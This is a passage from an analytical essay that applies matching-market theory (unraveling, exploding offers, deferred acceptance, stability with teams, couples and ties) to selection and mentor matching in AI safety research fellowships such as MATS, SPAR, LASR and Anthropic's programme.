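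Suppose also that a badly designed central procedure will give the best applicant to Sam and the second-best to Ruth. Ruth and the best applicant would then be a blocking pair. If Ruth waits, she gets 2. If she hires Lena early, she can expect

(2/3 × 4) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 1) = 3.17.

Lena can expect 7.83 if she waits and gets 10 if she accepts now, so she prefers to agree before the procedure runs, and the mentor does too. Several British regional medical matches collapsed because of early deals like this.

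A bad procedure does not always cause early hiring, however. If the second-best applicant were worth 3.67 to Ruth, she would get 3.67 by waiting and only 3.44 by hiring Lena early, so she would do better to wait.

A good procedure does not always prevent early hiring either. With the original values, if the final matching will be stable, Ruth will get the best applicant, Sam the second and Tess the third. Sam can expect 3.17 from hiring Lena early but only 2 from waiting. Lena accepts his offer because it gives her a certain 9, whereas she can expect 8.33 from waiting, since she might end up with Tess. If Ruth expects this, she should make Lena an offer first, because once Sam has hired Lena, Ruth can expect only 2.67 from waiting.

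Roth and Xing proved that this example has an equilibrium in which everyone matches early but none in which everyone waits. Matching early instead of waiting lowers Ruth's expected payoff from 4 to 3.17, while raising Sam's from 2 to 2.17 and Tess's from 1 to 1.67. The mentors' total stays at 7, so early hiring here only moves value from the strongest mentor to the others. But it can destroy value when fit matters. A law student may discover only late in the course whether they are good at litigation, and by then they may have committed to a firm that does little else.

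### Insurance against uncertain quality

Lena was not risk-averse, but she accepted Sam's offer because she had little to gain by waiting and much to lose. Risk-averse people have another reason to accept early offers. *Unraveling in Matching Markets* (Li and Rosen, 1998) treats the early contract as a form of insurance that nobody sells separately.

Suppose Omar has an even chance of turning out to be a strong researcher. If he does, he will get a place worth 100 to him, and otherwise nothing. Waiting is worth 50 on average, but if his satisfaction rises with the square root of the value, he would be equally happy with a guaranteed 25, so he will accept an early offer worth 40.

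If a strong fellow is worth 10 to a mentor, a weak one is worth 2, and Omar is equally likely to be either, hiring him early is worth 6 on average. A middling mentor who expects to get a fellow worth 5 by waiting will make him an early offer, but a famous mentor who can be sure of a strong fellow by waiting won't. Suen (2000), in *A Competitive Theory of Equilibrium and Disequilibrium Unravelling in Two-Sided Matching*, concluded more generally that if firms don't mind risk, mediocre firms have the greatest incentive to offer early contracts. This insurance makes the assignment worse, because some strong researchers will have committed to middling places.

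In Li and Rosen's model, early contracts are more likely when there are few applicants, when a small proportion look promising, and when applicants differ widely. A ban on early contracts hurts employers and helps less promising applicants. Its effect on more promising applicants depends on how they and employers would have shared the gains from early contracts.

New arrivals can lead people to match early even if they don't mind risk. *Chaos and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (2010) describes a small market in which another pair will arrive later. In one example, about 9.7% of pairs prefer to match at once. The partners in these pairs are similar and fairly high in quality, so they presumably have little to gain from the newcomers and something to lose.

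### Early moves that provoke others

Early hiring also makes waiting less attractive for everyone else. *Strategic complementarities and unraveling in matching markets* (Echenique and Pereyra, 2016) compares this to a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to.

One model has equal numbers of employers and workers. Suppose there are five mentors and five applicants. Within each group, quality runs from 1 to 5, with one person at each level, and nobody knows anyone's quality until the second period. When a mentor and an applicant match, each earns the product of their qualities. A mentor who matches in the first period gets a random applicant and can expect 3 × 3 = 9. Those who wait are matched in order of quality, the best with the best. If everyone waits, a mentor can expect (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11.

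Each early match removes a random mentor and a random applicant, so the best mentor may find that the best applicant has gone. With n mentors, m of whom go early, the value of waiting is

(n + 1)² × (2(n − m) + 1) / (6(n − m + 1)).

For five mentors, this gives the following values.

| Other mentors who go early | Value of waiting | Value of going early | A mentor goes early if delay costs more than |
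|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9 | 18% of the value of waiting |
| 1 | 10.8 | 9 | 17% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0% |

The last column matters because Echenique and Pereyra assume that people dislike delay to different degrees. Some want the matter settled, and others want time to move house or learn a new technique. The most impatient mentors go early, which makes waiting less valuable, so slightly more patient mentors go early too. If impatience is spread evenly across the full possible range, everyone goes early in any market with up to ten mentors. In larger markets there is also a stable outcome in which each mentor goes early with a probability just over three quarters.

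Much of the predicted early hiring comes from that assumption about impatience. In the market with five mentors, 82% of them would hire early even if they expected all the others to wait, so the chain reaction adds only the last 18%. In a very large market it adds almost nothing. But few mentors would give up nearly a fifth of a fellowship's value to hire two months sooner.

The table is more useful than the headline result. If every mentor lost something by delaying, but always less than 18%, there would be two equilibria, one where everyone waits and one where everyone goes early. Which one occurred would depend on what mentors expected each other to do, and a credible common date could change those expectations.

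### Plenty of applicants, but few good ones

Hiring dates drift earlier, or unravel, only if workers accept early offers. Workers in short supply can wait without much risk, so a shortage of workers doesn't easily explain unraveling, though it is often blamed. Niederle, Roth and Ünver (2009), in *Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply*, studied the problem with a model and a laboratory experiment in which workers' quality became known only late. In the model's equilibrium, people match early only when there is a surplus of applicants but a shortage of good ones.

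A small example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose two famous mentors and two little-known ones have one place each. Applicants value a place with a famous mentor at 100, a place with a little-known one at 60, and no place at 0. Mentors value a strong applicant at 10 and an ordinary one at 4, but nobody knows which are which until late in the season. A little-known mentor can make an early offer to an applicant picked at random.

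| Applicants | Strong applicants | Applicant's value of waiting | Little-known mentor's value of waiting | Little-known mentor's value of hiring early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 4 | 7 | Mentor offers, applicant refuses |
| 6 | 2 | 53 | 4 | 6 | Early match |
| 12 | 4 | 27 | 10 | 6 | Applicant would accept, mentor waits |

With four applicants, everyone will get a place, so nobody needs to settle for 60. With 12, there are enough strong applicants for all four mentors, so the little-known mentors do better to wait until they can tell who is strong. Both sides want to act early only with six applicants. An applicant might then end up without a place, and a little-known mentor has no chance of hiring a strong fellow once the famous mentors can see who is strong. If both little-known mentors hire early, each famous mentor's expected payoff falls from 10 to 8.

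Heavy competition for places therefore need not push dates earlier, provided that enough of the applicants are good.

### Is fixed pay the real cause?

The legal scholar George Priest (2010) argued in *Timing "Disturbances" in Labor Market Contracting* that these explanations miss the main cause of early hiring, which is monopsony, the power of employers to hold down pay. If hospitals cannot or will not compete for a young doctor by paying more, they compete by offering a job sooner. On this view, an early offer is a benefit, much like a higher salary, and a central match that abolishes early offers protects employers.

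Posner's *Matching Markets and Labor Monopsony* gives the example of two hospital programmes that both pay $60,000. Anne, an applicant, prefers programme A but would choose B for $70,000, which B would gladly pay. She still goes to A, because the American medical match requires each programme to pay all its residents at the same level the same salary and forbids private deals.

Priest's evidence was the narrow range of residents' pay. In the north-eastern United States in 2001, the middle half of salaries ran from $35,930 to $39,401. The range for new law associates in the same region was more than $77,500, which Priest thought reflected differences in talent more realistically.

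In his reply, Roth argued that unraveling is not necessarily efficient or a sign of monopsony. Markets often need rules about when people may trade, and they can fail if participants break those rules. He accepted that the market for new lawyers was competitive, but it had still unraveled badly, which is a problem for Priest's argument. Average starting pay at the largest New York firms rose by about a quarter in 1986, yet firms were still recruiting students years before they graduated.

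The lawyers' pay also weakens Priest's evidence. According to Roth and Xing, the middle half of starting salaries at the largest New York firms in 1990 spanned only $1,000, a narrower range than the residents'. Median pay ran from $30,000 at the smallest firms to $70,000 at the largest, so much of the wide range Priest reported among lawyers probably came from comparing small firms with large ones.

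Roth and Xing also showed in theory that flexible pay may not stop early hiring. Suppose Lena's work is worth 100 to Ruth, 80 to Sam and 50 to Tess, and each can offer her any salary. If all three wait, Ruth hires her for 80, just enough to outbid Sam. But Sam can offer her 60 early and refuse to bid again if she says no. Ruth would then have to beat only Tess, so Lena would get 50 by waiting. She therefore accepts Sam's 60. Sam gains 20, and Lena ends up doing work worth 80 instead of 100.

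Posner found Priest's diagnosis too simple but thought Priest had made a plausible case that the medical match sustained a harmful employers' cartel. Posner has since helped bring a lawsuit against the organisations behind a similar match for veterinary interns and residents, a connection he discloses. A match could both stop a wasteful race to hire early and hold down pay, so evidence of one effect would not rule out the other.

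Part of Priest's account applies to fellowships. Programmes set different stipends but seldom negotiate with individuals, so a lesser-known programme that wants a particular person has few ways to compete. It can offer a better project, offer more of the mentor's time, or make its offer first. Programmes don't need to collude for offers to move earlier in this way.

### How far mentorship meets these conditions

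In summer 2026, MATS's streams ranked 1.5 applicants for every offer the programme made, the same ratio of applicants to places as in the six-applicant example above. The comparison is rough, because a mentor may rank someone without thinking them outstanding, and another programme might have wanted many of the people MATS screened out. Still, competition for a small group of widely wanted applicants is plausible even when thousands apply.

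A researcher's quality also shows late, often after the fellowship has begun. Roth and Xing suggested that economics departments avoided very early hiring because they could not judge a student's promise until much of the dissertation existed. A fellowship may learn much less by waiting a couple of months, so it has less reason to wait, but it also loses less by hiring early. Choosing a second-year undergraduate for a fellowship after graduation would be a more serious mistake, because two more years of courses and projects would reveal a good deal.

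Running several cohorts a year should reduce the pressure to hire early. A programme that misses someone in November can try to recruit them for the next cohort, and a rejected applicant can apply again. MATS encourages people to reapply and lets those who applied earlier in 2026 reuse their details. Roth and Xing noted that universities can similarly hire someone as a professor later if they fail to hire them as a new PhD. Most hospitals and law firms could not recruit people later in this way.

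Frequent cohorts also make early offers harder to recognise, because an October offer is late for a programme that starts in November but early for one that starts in June.

### What the dates show

A simple test for early hiring is how long before the start date a programme makes its offers. MATS scheduled offers for its next cohort for early to mid-November, nine to eleven weeks before the start on 19 January 2027. For summer 2026, it planned to announce decisions between mid-March and early April for a start in June. Iliad (2026), which runs fellowships in applied mathematics for AI alignment, announced new cohorts starting in October, November and December because it wanted to bring people into the field quickly.

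The table also includes Anthropic's fellowship and the Stanford summer fellowship from the previous sections. Where a programme gives only a month, not an exact date, the interval covers the whole month.

| Cohort | Applications close | Offers | Start | Closing date to start | Offer to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 18 January | Mid-March to early April | June | 19–23 weeks | 8–15 weeks |
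| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September | Early to mid-November | 19 January | 19 weeks | 9–11 weeks |
| Iliad, November 2026 | 21 September | No date given | 2 November | 6 weeks | Under 6 weeks if offers follow the closing date |
| Iliad, December 2026 | 19 October | No date given | 1 December | 6 weeks | Under 6 weeks if offers follow the closing date |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 January | No date given | May | 16–20 weeks | No figure |
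| Anthropic, July 2026 | 12 January | No date given | July | 24–29 weeks | No figure |
| Stanford, summer 2027 | No figure | Most by 8 March | 21 June | No figure | At least 15 weeks for most |

These intervals are short compared with the two years American medical students once faced. Ten weeks is barely enough time to give notice at work, arrange a visa and find a tenant. Nothing in the table suggests that fellowships are choosing people absurdly early.

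But a short interval doesn't show that hiring dates are stable. Law firms also hired close to graduation before their dates began to shift earlier. If dates were drifting, the interval at the same programme would lengthen over several years, and two MATS cohorts from different seasons aren't enough to establish a trend. A programme might also lengthen the interval for reasons unrelated to competition, such as slow visas. The evidence would be stronger if a lesser-known programme hired earlier first and its competitors followed a season later.

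Formal offer dates can also fail to reflect early recruiting. A Toronto firm could follow every date in the articling match and still have chosen many of its students the summer before.

### Part-time programmes as early recruiting

SPAR and similar part-time programmes let a mentor work with a newcomer for some months before either considers a full-time fellowship. This resembles the law firms' summer jobs. In a survey of 1982 summer associates, 90% of those at the largest New York firms received permanent offers. Large firms across the country filled just over 60% of their new jobs with people who had been summer associates that year or had just finished clerking for a judge.

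Medicine developed its own version, the "audition elective", in which a student spends several weeks at a hospital before the match. According to Roth and Xing, over 80% of students interested in orthopaedic surgery or neurosurgery in 1991 had heard from at least one programme that an elective there would improve their chances. Students could do very few of these electives, so they had to narrow their choices early. Programmes had to choose whom to invite with even less information than they would have had at the match.

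A part-time research project could have the same effect if mentors reserved their fellowship places for people they had already supervised. Anyone who missed the part-time round would then be shut out of the fellowship, even though it still advertised places. Mentors would also be limited to the few people they had happened to take on months earlier.

Viewed more favourably, the part-time project may postpone the important decision until better information exists, as postdoctoral posts do in chemistry. Mentors learn far more from several months of joint work than from an essay and an interview, and application data at MATS have only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings. The project also requires less of the newcomer than a summer in Toronto, and SPAR admits a much larger share of its applicants than the selective fellowships do.

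At MATS, references from AI safety organisations are linked to being ranked by a stream. This may be because mentors favour people from familiar programmes, or because those people have learned more.

Most programmes probably already hold records that could separate these explanations. For each fellow, a programme would need to know whether the mentor had supervised them before, when that work began, and whether the mentor had discussed a place with them before applications opened. It could then compare former mentees with other applicants to the same stream who had similar test scores and experience. If former mentees had a large advantage only with the mentor they had worked with, that would suggest early recruiting, or at least that private information was valuable. An equal advantage with mentors who had never met them would suggest that the part-time programme had taught them something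 or had selected well.

To detect drift, programmes would need to publish the dates of their first interview, first offer, reply deadline and start for each cohort over several past years. They could also record which rival offer each applicant who turned them down took, and when that offer arrived. If programmes moved their dates soon after losing people to earlier offers, that would support Echenique and Pereyra's explanation. If middling programmes moved first and cautious applicants accepted, that would favour Li and Rosen's. If offers moved later as the number of strong applicants grew, the balance of supply and demand would be the more likely cause.

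## Deferred acceptance applied to mentors and projects

Early offers are attractive because anyone who waits may miss the best options. A clearinghouse is a central body that collects ranked lists from both sides and computes the assignment. It removes much of the risk of waiting for participants, because nobody commits until every list is in. Most clearinghouses that aim for a stable matching use a procedure called deferred acceptance, which comes from Gale and Shapley (2013), *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962.

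### The procedure on a small market

In the version where applicants propose, each applicant first applies to their favourite mentor. Each mentor provisionally holds the best applicants they have room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each mentor keeps the best of the new applicants and those already on hold, and rejects the others. This continues until every applicant is either on hold or has no mentor left to try. The provisional places become final only at that point, which is why the procedure is called deferred acceptance.

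Suppose mentors X, Y and Z have one place each, and four people apply.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant a | X | Y | Z | |
| Applicant b | X | Z | Y | |
| Applicant c | Y | X | Z | |
| Applicant d | X | Y | Z | |
| Mentor X | c | a | b | d |
| Mentor Y | a | d | c | b |
| Mentor Z | b | a | d | c |

The procedure takes five rounds.

| Round | Applications | On hold afterwards | Rejected |
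|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b and d to X; c to Y | a with X, c with Y | b and d |
| 2 | b to Z; d to Y | a with X, d with Y, b with Z | c |
| 3 | c to X | c with X, d with Y, b with Z | a |
| 4 | a to Y | c with X, a with Y, b with Z | d |
| 5 | d to Z | c with X, a with Y, b with Z | d |

X gets c, Y gets a, Z gets b, and d has no place. Every mentor has their first choice, while a, b and c each have their second. If the mentors had made the offers instead, each would have asked their first choice and the result would have been the same, so this is the market's only stable matching.

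Now suppose Y is nervous about the match because three of the four applicants prefer X, so Y makes c an exploding offer beforehand. Y is c's favourite, so c accepts. X then takes a, and Z takes b. But Y would rather have d than c, and d would rather join Y than go without a place, so Y and d are a blocking pair. Y's fear was also mistaken, because Y would have got a, Y's favourite applicant, by waiting.

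The early offer leaves Y with its third choice and X with its second, but a and c get their first choices. b still has Z, and d has no place either way. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, gives an example with the same structure. In the clearinghouse, d's application to Y in round 2 displaced c, who displaced a, who then displaced d, so a and c lost their first choices and d gained nothing.

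So a stable matching is not always the one applicants as a group would like best. But it lets a programme honestly explain to d that every mentor on d's list filled their place with someone they preferred to d. That explanation would be untrue after Y's early offer.

### What the procedure guarantees

Deferred acceptance always ends, because no applicant applies to the same mentor twice. Four applicants can make at most 12 applications to three mentors, and in this example they made nine.

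Deferred acceptance also always produces a stable matching. Suppose a is matched with Y but would rather have X. Then a must have already applied to X, and X rejected a for someone X preferred. Mentors only replace the people they are holding with people they like better, so X also prefers the fellow X ends up with to a. The same argument applies to every applicant and mentor, whatever their lists, so a stable matching always exists in a market like this.

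When applicants propose, each gets the best mentor they could have in any stable matching. To see why, suppose mentor X rejects applicant a in favor of applicant c, and that this is the first time a mentor has rejected someone they could be matched with in a stable matching. Any mentors who rejected c earlier could not be matched with c in a stable matching, so no stable matching gives c a mentor they prefer to X. A stable matching that gave X to a would therefore leave c worse off than with X. But X also prefers c to a, so c and X would be a blocking pair, and the matching could not be stable.

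Applicants also do best by ranking mentors in their true order, whatever anyone else does. Putting an unlikely favourite first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances with the next mentor on the list, who has not committed to anyone and treats late applications the same as early ones. Leaving acceptable mentors off the list never helps. If c listed only Y, for example, Y would still reject c when d applied, and c would end up without a place. The general proof is harder than this sketch, and Roth describes the original proofs as difficult. Applicants using this procedure would not have to estimate their chances with other mentors, as they must when deciding whether to accept an exploding offer.

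Mentors have no such guarantee. Suppose applicant a prefers mentor X and applicant b prefers mentor Y, while X prefers b and Y prefers a. If everyone is truthful, both applicants get their first choice. But if X falsely declares a unacceptable, a applies to Y, Y drops b, and b goes to X, giving X its first choice. Roth proved that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best strategy for everyone. A mentor would need to know a good deal about other people's lists to profit from lying, and a wrong guess could leave the mentor's place empty.

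A mentor with several places may also gain by reporting fewer. Suppose mentor X has two places and ranks applicants a, b, c in that order, while mentor Y has one place and ranks them b, c, a. Applicant a prefers Y, and the other two prefer X. If X reports both places, X gets b and c. If X reports only one, X rejects c, who goes to Y. Y then drops a, who goes to X. X drops b, who goes to Y, and Y drops c. X ends up with only a, which is better for X if a is worth more than b and c together, but the programme fills one place fewer and c is left unmatched. MATS limits this problem by deciding how many fellows each mentor may have, though a mentor can still take fewer.

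### Why the same people miss out

A further theorem is that, for any set of lists, the same applicants go without a place in every stable matching. This matters a great deal when places are scarce.

Suppose each mentor has one place, and compare the applicant-proposing matching with any other stable matching. Every applicant likes the applicant-proposing matching at least as much, so anyone placed in the other matching is also placed in this one. Every mentor likes the other matching at least as much, so any mentor with a fellow in the applicant-proposing matching also has one in the other. The two matchings therefore fill the same number of places, and so they place the same applicants.

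Changing who proposes, or choosing a stable matching that seems fairer, can therefore move fellows between mentors but cannot place anyone who would otherwise be unmatched. At MATS in summer 2026, streams ranked only 189 of roughly 2,200 applicants. No stable procedure could have placed the other 2,000 or so, because no stream had ranked them.

An extra place can help more than one person. If X had two places in the original example, X would take c and a, Y would take d, and Z would take b. Everyone would have a place, and a would also move up to their first choice. Y would be slightly worse off, with d instead of a.

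Giving up stability can fill some places that would otherwise stay empty, though it doesn't create new ones. Suppose applicant e would join mentor X or Y but prefers X, while applicant f would join only X. Each mentor has one place and would accept either applicant, but X prefers e. The stable matching puts e with X and leaves f and Y unmatched. Moving e to Y and giving f the place with X would match both applicants. CaRMS, which runs Canada's residency match, acknowledges that an algorithm could maximise the number of people matched, but objects that higher-ranked applicants would then have to accept less desirable places so that lower-ranked ones could do better. A fellowship that already fills nearly all its places could gain little from giving up stability.

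### Several projects under one mentor

Many mentors offer more projects than they have time to supervise. *Two Algorithms for the Student-Project Allocation Problem* (Abraham, Irving and Manlove, 2007) adapts deferred acceptance to university departments with the same problem. Students rank projects, and each lecturer ranks students. Each project has a limit on the number of students it can take, and each lecturer has a limit across all their projects.

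Suppose mentor X offers three projects with room for one fellow each but has time for only two fellows. Three applicants each apply to a different one of these projects. Each project has room for its applicant, but X can't take all three, so X rejects the one X ranks lowest. That person then applies to the next project on their list, which may belong to another mentor. A programme that treated the three projects as three separate mentors would have given X three fellows. If X had instead withdrawn a project in advance, X might have withdrawn the one X's favourite applicant wanted.

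The definition of a blocking pair has to change too. A student and a project block a matching if the student prefers that project to their current assignment and the lecturer would agree to the move. The lecturer agrees if both the project and the lecturer have room. If the project has room but the lecturer is full, the lecturer agrees if they already supervise the student or prefer the student to the weakest one they supervise. If the project is full, the lecturer agrees if they prefer the student to the weakest one on that project.

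Abraham and colleagues proved that a stable matching still always exists and that every stable matching leaves the same students unmatched. Each lecturer also gets the same number of students in every stable matching, but the number on each project can vary. In one of their examples, two lecturers supervise two students each. When students propose, all four get their first choice and work in pairs on two projects. When lecturers propose, each lecturer gets the two students they like best, and each student works alone on a separate project. A fellowship that changed which side proposed would admit the same people but might produce different research.

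This model gives each lecturer a single ranking of students for all their projects. That would not suit a mentor with one mathematical project and one that mostly needs software engineering. Lecturers could rank student-project pairs instead, but Abraham and colleagues found that the definition of stability available at the time for such rankings might let students gain by submitting shorter lists. They left finding a better definition as an open problem.

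Ties cause a different difficulty. Because mentors' judgements are noisy, a mentor may reasonably rank several applicants equally. Suppose mentor X is indifferent between a, who listed only X, and b, who listed X and then Y. If the tie goes to b, then b joins X, a has no place and Y has no fellow. If it goes to a, then b joins Y and both applicants have places. Both outcomes are stable because no mentor and applicant would both strictly gain by leaving their matches for each other. With ties, therefore, who goes unmatched can depend on which stable outcome is chosen.

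Finding the stable matching that fills the most places is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A programme with a hundred places could break the ties at random thousands of times and keep the best result, but a single random draw is safer if the programme wants honest rankings. Keeping the best of many draws would favour applicants with short lists, such as a, and give others a reason to shorten theirs.

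### Teams, couples and co-mentors

A stable matching may not exist when a mentor needs a particular combination of people. Suppose X has a project that requires both an engineer, e, and a mathematician, m. Y has one place and would take either but prefers e. The engineer prefers X and the mathematician prefers Y, so no matching is stable.

If X has both m and e, m leaves for Y, who has an empty place. X has no use for e alone and lets e go. Y then drops m for e. Now m has no place, and e would still rather be with X, so X can recruit both again. Under every possible assignment, someone has a reason to leave.

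Roth explains that deferred acceptance breaks down in such cases because an employer who loses one member of a team may want to withdraw an offer to another, who may already have turned down a different job to keep it. A mentor could avoid this problem by designing the project so that a second fellow would be welcome but one could make progress alone.

Couples create the same difficulty on the applicants' side, because whether one partner accepts a place depends on what the other gets. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), couples make up 5–10% of American medical residents. Research it surveys found that a stable matching almost always exists in large random markets with very few couples, but becomes much less likely as the share of couples grows. *Matching with Couples Revisited* (2010) showed that if couples remain a fixed share of the market, the chance that no stable matching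 exists need not shrink as the market grows.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) builds on a result by Nguyen and Vohra that, under a condition on couples' preferences, changing each hospital's capacity by at most two places is enough to make a stable matching possible. A hospital with 20 residents could probably manage that, but a mentor with one place might have to take nobody or take three people. Couples are probably a small problem for fellowships that bring everyone to the same city, though, because many combinations of mentors would suit them.

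Fellows may also care about who their teammates are. Gale and Shapley showed that stability can fail when people from a single group choose each other. Suppose four fellows must form two pairs. Fellow a most wants to work with b, b with c, and c with a, and all three like d least. Whoever is paired with d will want to leave, and is the first choice of one of the other two. If c is with d, for instance, b will leave a to join c. A programme can avoid this by asking fellows to rank projects instead of each other.

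Mentors who supervise together have to agree on one ranking of applicants, and majority voting may not produce one. If three co-mentors rank the applicants a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, which forms a cycle. Adding up scores never produces a cycle, though in this example it gives a three-way tie. Once the co-mentors have a list, the matching is stable with respect to that list, but one of them may still prefer a fellow matched elsewhere. A mentor who belongs to two streams raises a harder problem, because the model of Abraham and colleagues assigns each project to exactly one lecturer.

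### Preferences that form in interviews

Ranked lists are only as good as what people know when they write them. Mentors and applicants often change their minds about each other after half an hour's conversation. Since nobody can interview everyone, some mentors and applicants who would work well together will never find out.

*Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching* (2026) uses a version of stability that allows for this. A matching is "interim stable" if every matched pair has interviewed each other and no applicant and employer would both prefer each other given what the interviews have revealed so far. *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) gives a procedure for reaching one. Everyone starts with a provisional ranking based on what they expect. An applicant and an employer who rank each other first have an interview. If they still rank each other first afterward, the procedure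 matches them. Otherwise they update their lists, and the procedure continues.

In a market with n applicants and n positions, the number of interviews anyone needs is very likely to stay below a limit that grows with the square of log n. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 only quadruples that limit. But each interview depends on the results of earlier ones, so the procedure could cause delays like those of the psychologists' telephone day. With a few days between interviews, even a short sequence would take weeks. The theorem also assumes equal numbers of applicants and positions, which is far from true of most fellowships.

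A fellowship can more easily hold its interviews at the same time and collect rankings afterwards. MATS does this for mentors but apparently not for applicants. According to its winter 2027 timetable, applicants choose and rank streams in September, and mentors interview applicants in October and early November, then rank them. Unless applicants can revise their lists, their rankings are based on what they knew before meeting anyone. Letting them reorder their lists after the interviews would take almost no effort.

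A final match can consider only the pairs on the lists, which may be incomplete. Yeedrag, the blogger who recorded spending 22 hours on MATS, received a trial task from a mentor they had never applied to, apparently because the mentor thought they would fit the stream. A clearinghouse that used only the original lists could not have matched the two, so it would need to let applicants add a stream at this stage.

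### How well MATS matches its fellows

MATS uses rankings from both mentors and applicants to decide its offers. Its selection data for summer 2026 include how each of the 108 people who accepted an offer had ranked the stream they joined.

| Position of the stream on the fellow's own list | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
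| Not on a list | 18 | 17% |

According to the analysis's notes, the 18 people in the last row had no preference list on record, so they did not necessarily join a stream they had rejected. Of the 90 who had one, 44% got their first choice and 73% got one of their top three.

This is a good result for the fellows, but it doesn't show that the matching was stable. In the example with X, Y and Z, the stable matching gave nobody their first choice, while the unstable one gave two people theirs. A programme could therefore raise its share of first choices by making its matching less stable. The matching could also be stable even though 24 fellows joined their fourth choice or lower, if the streams they preferred had filled their places with people those streams ranked higher. The table also leaves out applicants who, like d, got no place, and they can form blocking pairs too.

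To test for stability, MATS would have to check, for each applicant, every stream they preferred to their own result. The applicant and stream would form a blocking pair if the stream had ranked the applicant and had either an empty place or a fellow it ranked lower. MATS should have most of the data it needs. Streams ranked applicants in only 257 cases, not counting one stream that ran its own selection, so if about a hundred of these led to placements, only around 150 pairs would be left to check. People without a preference list would have to be left out or asked what they had wanted.

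MATS's published account doesn't specify a matching algorithm. The method could be deferred acceptance, or a program that minimises fellows' average rank, or staff working through a spreadsheet. The analysis of summer 2026 describes top-ranked applicants getting offers and lower-ranked ones joining the waiting list, but not what happened when two streams wanted the same person. Without knowing the rule, applicants can't be sure that an honest ranking is their best strategy. MATS could remove this doubt by publishing the rule.

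The choice of algorithm may matter less than it seems. If the 257 rankings and the 189 ranked applicants cover the same streams, at least 121 of those applicants appeared on only one stream's list. Their placement depended on whether that stream had room, and their preferences among other streams could make no difference. Treating applicants' rankings differently could directly change assignments only for those on two or more lists, at most 68 people, though each change could affect others by freeing a place. The choice of algorithm would matter more if mentors submitted longer lists.

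SPAR leaves more to individual mentors. According to SPAR, it evaluates each project application independently, and the mentor chooses whom to shortlist. In autumn 2025 it rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then got in touch and were surprised by the rejection, apparently because of a misunderstanding about how selection worked. Yeedrag got a place after speaking to Kairos, the organisation behind SPAR. Yeedrag and one of the mentors may have formed a blocking pair, but yeedrag's account doesn't establish whether either mentor had an empty place or preferred yeedrag to someone they had already taken. The case also shows that a clear procedure for submitting choices can matter as much as the algorithm.

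### Matching after admission

Some programmes admit people first and match them with mentors later. Anthropic closed applications for its first fellowship cohort of 10 to 15 people on 20 January 2025 and planned to match fellows with mentors and projects in March. It has kept this general approach. In a later announcement, Anthropic said that mentors pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose a project and shape it with the mentor. The posting for the 2026 cohorts also mentions a matching process but doesn't specify an algorithm.

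Admitting fellows before matching them with mentors makes the matching much smaller and better informed. A dozen fellows can hear every pitch and talk to every mentor without worrying about whether they will have a place. Doctoral rotations give students even more information, since they work in several laboratories before choosing one.

But admitting applicants before matching them also changes who gets in. A mathematician with mediocre programming skills might fail a general coding assessment and never reach the matching stage, even if one mentor would have ranked them first. Selection by mentors is better at finding people with unusual strengths. Central admission suits programmes whose projects need similar skills. Anthropic's programme loses less by using a common standard because its fellows all do empirical work and must be fluent in Python.

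Programmes that have already promised places must also find a mentor for any fellow whom no mentor ranks. They can ask mentors to rank everyone, but then a mentor may have to accept someone they didn't want. Or they can keep a few more mentoring places than fellows, which helps only if some mentors are flexible.

LASR Labs, a London programme, also matches participants after admission, but into teams. Its winter 2027 announcement describes a "week 0" in which participants study and criticise a handful of possible projects. They then state their preferences, and LASR matches them into teams of three or four. Writing in December 2025, yeedrag said instead that participants form a team first and then get a project. The practice may have changed since then, and LASR's own description is the better guide to the coming cohort.

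Either way, applicants must accept a place before they know whether they will like any of the projects. This was a serious drawback for yeedrag, and it would be for anyone with a settled research agenda. A newcomer, however, may form much better preferences by spending a week comparing projects than by reading descriptions in September.

LASR's announcement mentions participants' preferences but no ranking by supervisors. If supervisors have no preference about which participants they get, stability adds little, and the programme can look for the assignment that participants like best. Abraham and colleagues note that standard network-flow methods can do this. Minimum team sizes are harder to handle. If 12 participants choose among five projects that each need at least three people, at least one project can't run. Choosing which to drop may affect participants more than how LASR assigns them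 to the rest. If supervisors do rank participants, a stable matching that meets the minimum sizes may not exist.

### Showing mentors how applicants ranked them

In the Maryland summer programme, students rank three projects, and MPower shows each mentor how every applicant ranked the mentor's project and the others. Mentors submit their own rankings after the interviews.

Gale and Shapley noted at the start of their paper that an applicant who tells a college it is their third choice may reasonably fear that this will hurt their chances. The theorem about honest ranking assumes that applicants' rankings don't affect mentors' preferences, which is false if a mentor prefers students who put the project first.

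Suppose a student values project P at 100 and project Q at 80, and would get nothing otherwise. If the student honestly puts P first, the chance of an offer is 10% from P and 20% from Q. Putting Q first changes these to 5% and 40%. If the offers are independent, honesty is worth

0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 80 = 24.4,

while putting Q first is worth

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.40 × 80 = 35.4.

The student should therefore rank Q first, and the mentor of P may never learn that P was the student's favourite. Students who know which projects are popular will make these strategic choices better than those who don't.

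MPower's offer process can also leave blocking pairs. The programme waits until it has rankings for every project, which prevents mentors from rushing ahead of each other. But if several mentors rank the same student first, that student must choose before the programme offers a place to the next person on those mentors' lists. If the student's favourite mentor ranked them second and that mentor's first choice goes elsewhere a day later, the student may already have committed to another project. Letting students hold their best offer until the offers stop would turn the process into deferred acceptance with mentors proposing.

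Some of this information can still help mentors decide whom to interview, as preference signals do. The difficulty comes from using one list as both a signal and a statement of preferences. A programme could let students send one or two signals before the interviews and collect a confidential ranking afterwards. A student could then signal to Q, where the signal might lead to an interview, and still rank P first.

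## Evidence from medical residency and fellowship matches

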